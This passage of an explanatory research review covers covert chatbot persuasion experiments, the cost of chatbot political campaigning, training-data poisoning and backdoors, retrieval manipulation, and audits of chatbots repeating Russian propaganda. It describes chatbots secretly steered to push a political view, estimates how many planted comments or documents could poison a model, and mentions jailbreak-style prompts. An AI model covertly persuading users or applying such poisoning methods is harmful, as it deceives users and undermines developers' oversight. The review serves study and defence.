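The most likely reason is that each mention was brief. A typical conversation with a covert argument contained 54 words about UBI, and the person had usually asked about something else. The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations, or three or four conversations and perhaps 200 words in total for each exposed person. That is close to the 212 words of the open conversation, but it had far less effect. A few passing remarks seem to persuade less than one sustained argument in which the chatbot can answer objections. Some of the remarks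 also argued only weakly for UBI, because the chatbot often described its benefits and then expressed doubts about it.

Repeated attempts at persuasion did not clearly have more effect. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each would give the chatbot. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of an effect building up.

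Timing probably contributed too, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately and that of the covert one up to eight weeks after a mention. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to raise the subject in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on an exposed person was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but still well below 0.36. These people may also have differed in other ways. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later, so fading alone could hardly explain a sixfold difference.

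The chatbot could have argued for longer or raised UBI more often, but users noticed even its brief remarks. The covert group was more likely than the ordinary group to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, about 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and the covert group sent roughly as many messages as the others during the experiment. Still, a company that secretly pushed a political view would risk losing customers for a very small persuasive effect.

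### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign can pay for exposure instead of waiting for the topic to come up. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. Persuading a voter here means gaining one more supporter for a policy, in this case lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, rather than changing someone's vote in an election.

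For adverts, they began with a three-minute video that increased support by about 5 percentage points five weeks later. People ignore adverts more easily at home than in an experiment, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive. They used the lowest answer, 1%, which leaves 0.05 points, or one persuaded viewer in 2,000. Campaign staff priced YouTube adverts at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each, so persuading one viewer would cost $100.

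The chatbot also had an effect of about 5 points after five weeks, so one voter takes 20 conversations. The researchers tried three ways of getting people to talk:

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advert on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same kind of advert with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the researchers cut the adverts' effect to 1% of its original size and left the chatbot's unchanged, as they acknowledge. The median expert expected 14% of the adverts' effect to remain, which would bring their cost down to about $7 per voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. Nobody knows how much the chatbot's effect should be reduced, and people who choose to start a conversation may be more attentive than people waiting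 for a video to end. The estimate for Meta is on the high side, though, since it is based on the full 5-point effect for anyone who typed even one message.

Chatbots would need to become much more persuasive to make up for a large discount. In the 2026 experiments, their immediate effect on the tuition issue was about one and a half times that of an advert. If their lasting effect were larger by the same proportion, the cost per voter would fall by a third, from $48 to $32. The published experiments do not show whether it was, because the researchers measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

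Scale is also a problem, because a chatbot's much larger effect on each person it talks to is offset by how few people reply. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert with the reward, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 voters, or 0.04% of those who saw it. The video adverts would persuade 0.05%, even with the harshest discount.

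Simon (2026) likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that attention is harder to obtain than persuasiveness. Public attitudes may make it harder still. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain judged descriptions of campaign contact. They found contact by an AI chatbot less acceptable than contact by a human and a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. It also lowered their trust in the organisation behind it, but did not make them consistently less willing to take part. Because participants never received a message from a campaign, the study is better evidence of how chatbots affect a campaign's reputation than of how many people would reply.

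### Conditions that the field experiment did not test

The covert chatbot had to wait for a suitable question, while a persona on social media can write first, so it would not be limited by how often the topic comes up. But strangers can ignore a persona's message, and they have less reason to trust it than an assistant they have used for weeks. Participants also did not encounter a swarm of personas that all agreed with one another. A swarm might persuade people by making an opinion look popular, so its effect could be larger than that of one assistant repeating an argument.

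Velez and colleagues also did not study an election. They expect smaller effects where people already have firm loyalties, but note that a small effect could matter in a close race. If a third of voters used a chatbot that moved each user's chance of supporting a candidate by 1 percentage point, the candidate's share would change by about a third of a point, and elections are occasionally closer than that. But such a chatbot would have few natural opportunities to influence voters. In the months before the 2026 midterm elections, only about 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' platform were about those elections.

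Eight weeks is short compared with the years someone might keep an assistant. The weekly surveys give no reason to expect steady growth, but an effect could still appear only after much longer use. The researchers had planned to survey participants again four weeks after the experiment ended but dropped the plan because the initial effect was so small.

A chatbot that raised politics openly would reach more people and could argue at length. In May 2025 Grok did something close to this when it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The episode quickly became public, which suggests such an effort would be hard to hide, but no one has measured its effect on users' opinions.

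Some commentators conclude from the lack of visible results that AI persuasion does not work outside studies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to highly persuasive models, so their success ought to be noticeable. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) claims only that current systems probably do not out-persuade professionals outside the lab. The lack of visible results is good evidence against very large effects, but only weak evidence against an effect of 1 percentage point, which Velez and colleagues could not reliably distinguish from zero even with 2,566 people and a control group.

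The experiment also changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training or the web pages it could retrieve. Someone who altered the training or the web pages would not have to wait for an opportunity or add anything that looks out of place.

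## How training data can be poisoned

Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Suppose the operator who wants people to distrust Ostrey's tap water posts claims about contamination under hundreds of online news stories. If a developer trains a model on those pages and the model then warns users about the water, the operator has poisoned the model. The attempt fails if the developer's filters discard the pages.

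A resident who believes the same false claim and posts it for her neighbours could affect the model in the same way, but she would not be poisoning it, because she did not post the claim to influence the model. To establish that poisoning occurred, an investigator therefore has to find out who placed the text and why, and whether it reached the training data and changed the model.

### Other causes of a slanted answer

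A chatbot can repeat a false claim even if nobody has tampered with its training data. In manipulated retrieval, an operator publishes a page for the system's web search to find, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Misinformation without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) mentions an early case. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry because its voice assistant, Alexa, had given antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers based on misleading web pages. The fault was in how Alexa chose its sources, not in its training. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) argues that for systems that look up documents, instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than data poisoning.

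A data void makes both routes easier. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses the term for searches for which relevant information is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. Ostrey's water is probably a data void, since only a few dozen pages mention it. The void exists whether or not anyone exploits it, but fifty false pages from one operator would outnumber the honest ones.

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, popularised the term "LLM grooming" in 2025 when it warned about the Pravda network. LLM grooming means publishing large amounts of material online so that language models will repeat it. The term is broader than data poisoning in that it includes material that reaches an answer through retrieval as well as training. However, it does not cover attempts to poison a model with only a few hundred documents.

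Training data can also be slanted without anyone intending to influence models. People who are happy with their tap water seldom write about it, so forum posts about Ostrey's water may be mostly complaints, and a model trained on them may give too negative a picture of it. Propaganda that a government writes for human readers can have a similar effect. It counts as poisoning only if the government also meant it to influence models, which outsiders can rarely establish.

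Finally, whoever controls a chatbot can steer it directly. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed the chatbot's "white genocide" remarks of May 2025 on an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. Such a change takes effect immediately and doesn't require anyone to plant text for the model to pick up.

### A test based on removing the text

Removing the planted pages about Ostrey would help tell these causes apart. If the chatbot's answer would change only after the developer retrained the model without the pages, the cause is data poisoning. If it would change as soon as someone deleted them from the web, the cause is manipulated retrieval. An operator may have succeeded through both routes, so removing the pages from only the training data or only the web might not change the answer. If the answer would stay the same after both removals,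 it must come from something else, such as the system prompt or a slant in the remaining text.

Outsiders can rarely run the full test, because they would need the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model. The data is available for Olmo 3, a family of models from the research institute Ai2. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), anyone can download it along with the code, and a tool called OlmoTrace links parts of an answer to matching training text. A match suggests where the model may have learned something, but the model might have given the same answer without that document.

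Researchers can sometimes switch off a commercial chatbot's web search and repeat the question. If the chatbot still makes the false claim, retrieval did not cause it, though several other explanations remain. Researchers can learn much less from an answer given with search on. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* nevertheless describes Pravda articles as part of the training data of major chatbots. It also cites a study which found that chatbots repeated the network's claims, but retrieval could have produced those answers.

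### What 250 documents can do

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase is present, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it. Belief manipulation makes a model favour a claim or a side when answering ordinary questions, with no trigger needed. An operator who wants to mislead the people of Ostrey needs belief manipulation, because residents will ask about their water in their own words and will not know a trigger phrase.

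The best-known result on data poisoning concerns a backdoor. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models learned from 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this data.

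Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

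The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the greater amount of clean text.

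The researchers again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data when they tested two other backdoors. One made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The other made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests after they poisoned the fine-tuning data used in post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, so a backdoor that a model learns early may fade before training ends.

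### Why the number does not carry over to opinions

The experiment tested how a model responds to a rare trigger, so it does not show that 250 articles can change a chatbot's opinions, although people often cite it as proof of this. A rare trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so the planted documents are the model's only evidence about what should follow it. Planted claims about vaccines or the war in Ukraine compete with a huge number of other pages on the same subject, and a larger dataset usually contains more of those pages.

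An operator could use a common word as the trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker might make a model answer certain phrases with nonsense to keep users from getting useful information on a topic. But if the trigger were the name of a well-known politician, the planted documents would again have to compete with ordinary text, and 250 might not be enough.

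Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish straight after pretraining, before any post-training to turn the models into assistants. Post-training might weaken a planted opinion even if pretraining had established it.

For at least one effect of poisoning, the share of the data does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much poisoned text damages a model's general ability to predict clean text. They compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same size and found that the damage approximately followed a power law:

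damage ≈ C × (share of poisoned text)^a

Here C and a are numbers that researchers fit to the results. The simplest theory predicts that a is 2, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth should cut the damage to a hundredth. In this theory, a well-trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which a small push barely raises. Halder and colleagues instead found values of a that were not whole numbers and that changed with the model's size and the length of its training. If a were 1.3, for example, a tenth of the poison would still do about a twentieth of the damage. They propose that rare examples are responsible, because training that helps a model learn more from rare clean text also gives planted text more influence.

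Under such a law, 250 documents would do less general damage as the dataset grew. The researchers did not test whether a model's beliefs follow a similar law, so neither study shows how much text is needed to manipulate them.

### The chance that planted text reaches a dataset

In these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned text into the training data themselves, but an outside operator has to publish the text and hope that developers collect it. The inclusion probability is the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in a finished training dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated it for an operator who posts comments on other people's websites.

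Developers build many training datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages in which DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding Pravda articles. Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from the archive for comment sections, replaced real comments with their own text in a copy of the data, and ran the copy through the filters used for Olmo 3. They posted nothing on live websites.

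| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

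The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the calculation is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At this rate, an operator who wanted 250 pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Most of these attempts would end immediately because the page has no comment section. Only about 6,500 would result in a comment, and automated accounts could easily post that many.

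The calculation's figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment, where poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much text. Nobody has shown that so little text would plant even a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data (0.067%). An operator would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every suitable page. Even then, the comparison would look much less alarming if measured in tokens, because each affected document would be mostly someone else's article with a short comment underneath, while a Wikipedia document consists entirely of Wikipedia text.

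The inclusion probability could be too high or too low. Some websites block automated comments in ways that an archived page does not reveal, and commercial developers use their own crawlers and filters. The estimate also applies only to comments. Graf and colleagues concluded that poisoning through online adverts would not work, because the text of the adverts does not appear in the plain text that developers collect.

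### How much text a planted preference might need

Graf and colleagues tested belief manipulation separately. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which this material made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. To test a model, they took new sentences praising the favoured company, made a second version of each with the two companies' names swapped, and checked which version the model rated as more likely. An unbiased model would rate the version praising the favoured company as more likely about half the time.

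They repeated the test after a simple form of post-training, in which the model learned from examples of chat and safe answers. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned models preferred the favoured company than clean models of the same size did.

| Parameters | 0.001% poisoned, after pretraining | 0.001%, after post-training | 0.1% poisoned, after pretraining | 0.1%, after post-training |
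|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Even the lowest rate, 0.001%, had a clear effect on the larger models before post-training. Reaching that rate in a modern dataset would take far more than 250 comments. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens, so the operator would need to contribute 59 million. If each comment were 50 tokens long, that would be about 1.2 million comments in the finished dataset. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the operator would have to try roughly 900 million pages, almost 5,000 times as many as in the backdoor calculation.

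However, 0.001% is only the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested, and a lower one might also work. The number of planted tokens may matter more than their share of the training data. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model's data included roughly 260,000 planted tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and the 709-million-parameter model's included about 284,000 at 0.001%. The planted text shifted the smaller model's preference by 9.5 points and the larger one's by 11.1, although its share of the data differed tenfold.

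This looks more like the backdoor result than the argument about competing text would suggest. If about 284,000 tokens were enough at any scale, the operator would need about 5,700 comments in the dataset and would have to try over 4 million pages instead of 900 million. But a single comparison between small models cannot establish that this amount is enough at any scale. The largest of these datasets had about 52 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of Olmo 3's, and the planted texts were about brands, on which the rest of the data may contain no strong preference. A much better test would hold the number of planted texts constant while the dataset grew, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors.

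### What survives post-training

Post-training removed most of the planted preference, and more in larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept 40% of the effect (7.4 of 18.6 points), while the model with 709 million parameters kept 4% and the largest kept 14%. The largest model's preference ended up only two or three points above normal whether the planted text had made up 0.001% or 0.1% of its data, so using a hundred times as much apparently made almost no difference.

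Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so differences of two or three points could easily be noise. The trend is discouraging for anyone hoping to plant opinions, but the models were much smaller than commercial chatbots and their post-training was simpler. The questions after post-training were also in the chatbot's conversation format rather than the format of the planted text, so some of the preference may have survived without showing up in the test.

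### Established facts and medical claims

A preference between two car makers should be easier to plant in a model than a claim that contradicts facts it has already learned well. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested false claims about familiar facts, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal or that the square root of 49 is 8. The researchers continued the pretraining of finished models with up to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 such facts, and varied how much of the text was false.

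When 10% of the training text was false, the models favoured the false answer in 5–9% of cases. With equal amounts of true and false text, that share rose to 27–33%. It passed 55% only when at least 90% of the text was false. The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for all mixes from 50% to 100% false text, which overstates the result for an even split.

These results support the idea that true statements protect a model against false ones on the same subject. Even when the new text was evenly divided between true and false statements, the models mostly kept what they had learned before. But the experiment heavily favoured the attacker, because the additional training contained only the disputed facts. An operator could not realistically supply half of all the text a developer adds to a model, but they might supply half of the text about Ostrey's water. A data void therefore helps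 an operator influence a model through training for much the same reason that it helps them do so through retrieval.

The models' beliefs also often stayed stable for a long time and then flipped within a short stretch of training. A developer who checks a model only occasionally could therefore miss the moment when it changes. When all the text was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. The false beliefs carried over only partly to Russian, where the poisoned models gave unclear answers more often.

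Poisoning a model with medical misinformation seems to take a much smaller share of the training data. Researchers at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, planted AI-written falsehoods in the Pile, a widely used training dataset, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main finding, that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led the resulting model to produce 4.8% more harmful content. The replaced tokens made up 0.001% of the data, or about 2,000 articles. According to NYU Langone, the standard benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoning.

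TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this rate, but the increase over a clean model is more informative, because clean models make medical errors too. The researchers also estimated that poisoning a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100, which covers only writing the articles. They put theirs straight into the dataset, whereas many of an outside operator's articles would be missed by the crawler or removed by filters. The estimate also assumes that the necessary share of poisoned data stays at 0.001%, in which case poisoning Olmo 3's data would take about 118,000 articles of the same length.

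### From a false fact to a false story

Most of these studies judge poisoning by whether a model favours the planted answer when asked directly. Tian and Rizoiu examined what happens when the model has to use the planted information. They further trained eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on data that included 1,000 false statements about each chosen country, such as "Berlin is the capital of France". For the control models, they put the true statement in the same positions.

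When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of comparisons. The researchers then tested them in a guessing game, in which a model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each on whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. Poisoning raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The rule can correct one wrong answer, which explains part of the gap, but even on single questions the smallest model often failed to apply the false fact it had learned.

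The game also revealed errors that direct questions would have missed. In a version with 500 false statements per country, the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 games, but in 26 of those it still preferred the true capital when asked directly. All eight models also became worse at the game, and sometimes the mixture of true and false answers led to a city that was neither. Testing models only by asking them for the capital of France would therefore overstate the damage in some and miss it in others.

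The researchers also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and charged 24 for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

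The model trained on the false posts mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after training on the unrelated text. Most of the questions did not mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the false figure of 183. Others gave figures such as 13 or 133, so a fact-checker searching for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15 answers.

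The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts was responsible. Text that described "arrests for arson" led to the false story in 58% of answers, even when it gave the correct number, 24. Text that gave the false number but described the charges correctly never led to it. An operator could therefore plant a misleading story using only correct figures. However, the planted posts made up 1.76% of the additional training data, 1,760 times the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how little misinformation is needed than of what a model learns from it.

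Correcting a poisoned model can also appear to work when it has not. When false capitals had replaced the true ones in training, further training on the correct facts made the models prefer the true capital again in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But in the guessing game, they picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from chance. Clean models that received the same correction scored 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the open web, the corrected models got 82.7% of the games right.

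## Whether propaganda has changed what chatbots say

Researchers have caught chatbots repeating Russian propaganda in several tests, and some conclude that Russia has managed to manipulate them. That conclusion needs four premises:

- Operators publish the material for machines to read.
- It gets into training data, or chatbots find it through retrieval.
- Chatbots repeat it.
- They would have answered differently if the operators had never published it.

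People often overlook the last premise, that the chatbot would have answered differently without the propaganda. Suppose an operator publishes fifty pages claiming that Ostrey's water is contaminated, and a chatbot cites one of them when warning a user not to drink the water. If a hundred residents had already posted the same rumour, the chatbot might have given the same warning without the operator's pages.

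There is good evidence that chatbots have retrieved and repeated Russian propaganda, but much less that the Pravda network, the operation commentators blame most often, changed their answers. The best evidence that propaganda has changed the models themselves concerns Chinese state media, which the government apparently produced for human readers.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers it. The network became widely known a year later through *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation. According to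 the report's full text in the AI Incident Database, the network then had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. About 70 targeted Europe, and about 40 published in Russian, some under the names of Ukrainian cities and regions.

The sites copy their articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project estimated that they published about 20,000 articles every two days, or 3.6 million a year. Hardly anyone reads them. The main English-language site had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the network's 67 Telegram channels had 43 followers on average.

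The network publishes a great deal for very few readers, possibly because it is meant to influence language models. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, considers that purpose almost certain. The network's English-language site provides crawlers with a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easy to collect. According to NewsGuard, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

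This evidence is circumstantial. Dougan was describing a strategy, and NewsGuard does not claim that he runs the network. Most commercial websites also have sitemaps. The network started in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its founders probably didn't design it for chatbots, although its purpose may have changed. A contractor whom the Russian government pays by the article might also publish millions of articles that nobody reads. Still, the network kept expanding long after it failed to attract human readers, so it is plausible that its operators want machines to read it.

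### How often chatbots repeat the claims

For the March 2025 report, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 15 false stories the network had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts per story. One was neutral, one assumed the story was true, and one tried to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false story, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither. Fifty-six answers (12%) linked to a Pravda article that contained a false claim.

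One of the prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Donald Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the false story as fact.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in October 2025. On one day that April, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

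Five of the questions came from NewsGuard. Another three were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five were about details that the researchers had found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

Much of the gap between 34% and 5% probably comes from how the prompts were worded. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, which makes it easy to answer no, while NewsGuard's prompt asked why he had done so. If NewsGuard's neutral prompts had also produced false answers 5% of the time, the other two kinds would have had to produce them 48% of the time on average for the overall rate to reach a third. NewsGuard did not publish separate rates for the three kinds of prompt, so nobody outside the company can check this.

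NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that confirmed the claim. They also ran their test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, so a chatbot searching for one of the false stories NewsGuard tested could have found NewsGuard's debunking of it.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), counted sources instead of false claims. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in each of five languages. Russian state media or other sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state appeared in 18% of the answers. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for loaded ones and 24% for prompts that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. It varied little by language.

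Only two of the links in ISD's audit led to the Pravda network. One reason may be that ISD did not test Copilot, which had produced 28 of the 34 answers citing Pravda in the *Misinformation Review* study.

The highest recent figure concerns a different Russian operation. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien reported on a study by Demos, a British think tank, in the Euronews article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Demos took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company. One claim was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

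The researchers prompted five models in English, French and German. In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the foundation's claims or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

These figures may not apply to the products that most people use. OpenAI told Euronews that it had since retired GPT-4.1 Mini, the model in the study, and had offered it only to developers. Mistral also said that Demos had tested its raw model rather than its finished assistant.

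| Audit | Chatbots or models | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false stories, each in 3 styles | 450 | 34% repeated the story; 12% linked to Pravda |
| *Misinformation Review*, October 2025 | 4 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited Pravda |
| ISD, October 2025 | 4 | 15 questions in 5 languages | 300 | 18% cited a Russian state source |
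| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | 50 claims in 3 languages | 3,000 | 17% served the operation's aims |

Chatbots do repeat Russian propaganda, but the rates depend so heavily on the questions asked that comparing them reveals little about whether the problem is growing. The 416 answers in the *Misinformation Review* study came from only 13 questions, so they show how chatbots handle those questions but are weak evidence about Russian claims in general. All four teams chose their own questions, and none measured how often ordinary users ask about Armenian laboratories or Zelensky's supposed ban on Truth Social.

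### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids rather than to successful grooming. They argue that if the network had groomed the chatbots, answers to all sorts of questions would cite it. But all 34 citations came in answers to five narrow questions, and none came in the 96 answers to the three broad ones. A search about NATO forces in Ukraine returns plenty of good reporting, while a search about 13 laboratories in Armenia returns little except the propaganda.

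In their data, only 4 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited Pravda, although the debate tends to conflate supporting false claims with citing the network. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited Pravda. Most of the other answers that cited Pravda expressed some doubt about the claim, though ten presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which is still useful to a propagandist.

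NewsGuard agrees that data voids matter. Crovitz, one of its chief executives, titled a commentary *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The disagreement is about whether anyone exploits them on purpose. Sadeghi (2025) argues in *AI and Data Voids* that Russia does, citing the case of Jepp Hansen. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a missile strike had killed a Danish F-16 pilot of that name who was training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military denied having any such instructor. Hardly anything else online mentioned the name, so chatbots that searched for it found the false story and repeated it. A propagandist can therefore create a data void by inventing a person.

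Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network does not behave like an operation that targets data voids. It translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, including stories that Western media cover thoroughly, rather than concentrating on obscure topics. This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but an operator who publishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill some voids without knowing where they are. Data voids explain when the network's pages reach a chatbot's answers, which is compatible with its operators hoping to reach them.

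Whether Pravda pages changed a chatbot's answer depends on what the chatbot would have found without them. NewsGuard's May 2025 audit comes close to testing this. By then some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites, but they still repeated the false claims and cited other Russian propaganda sites instead. Sadeghi sees this as a sign that the claims have saturated the web. The finding also suggests that the Pravda pages often made no difference, because the network copies material available elsewhere.

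Much of that material is on ordinary websites. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) examined search results in several languages and found that a blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the documents supporting Russian propaganda. Mainstream outlets had published some of them.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells AI companies data for recognising false claims and the sites that spread them. It later tested its own products in *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, which put the network at more than 200 sites. This interest is a reason to want the audit's full list of prompts, though it does not make the audit wrong. NewsGuard did not publish that list, as Alyukov and colleagues did for their study.

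An experiment can show more directly whether retrieved propaganda changes answers, because researchers control what the model retrieves. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as which country Crimea belongs to. The models answered with no documents, with Wikipedia articles or with articles from state media.

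When models retrieved articles from a country's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which were meant for foreigners. Accuracy, measured by agreement with Wikipedia, fell in 8 of 16 set-ups and rose in 2. When the models could retrieve state media from all the countries in a dispute, their answers in different languages agreed more with one another but tended to be less accurate.

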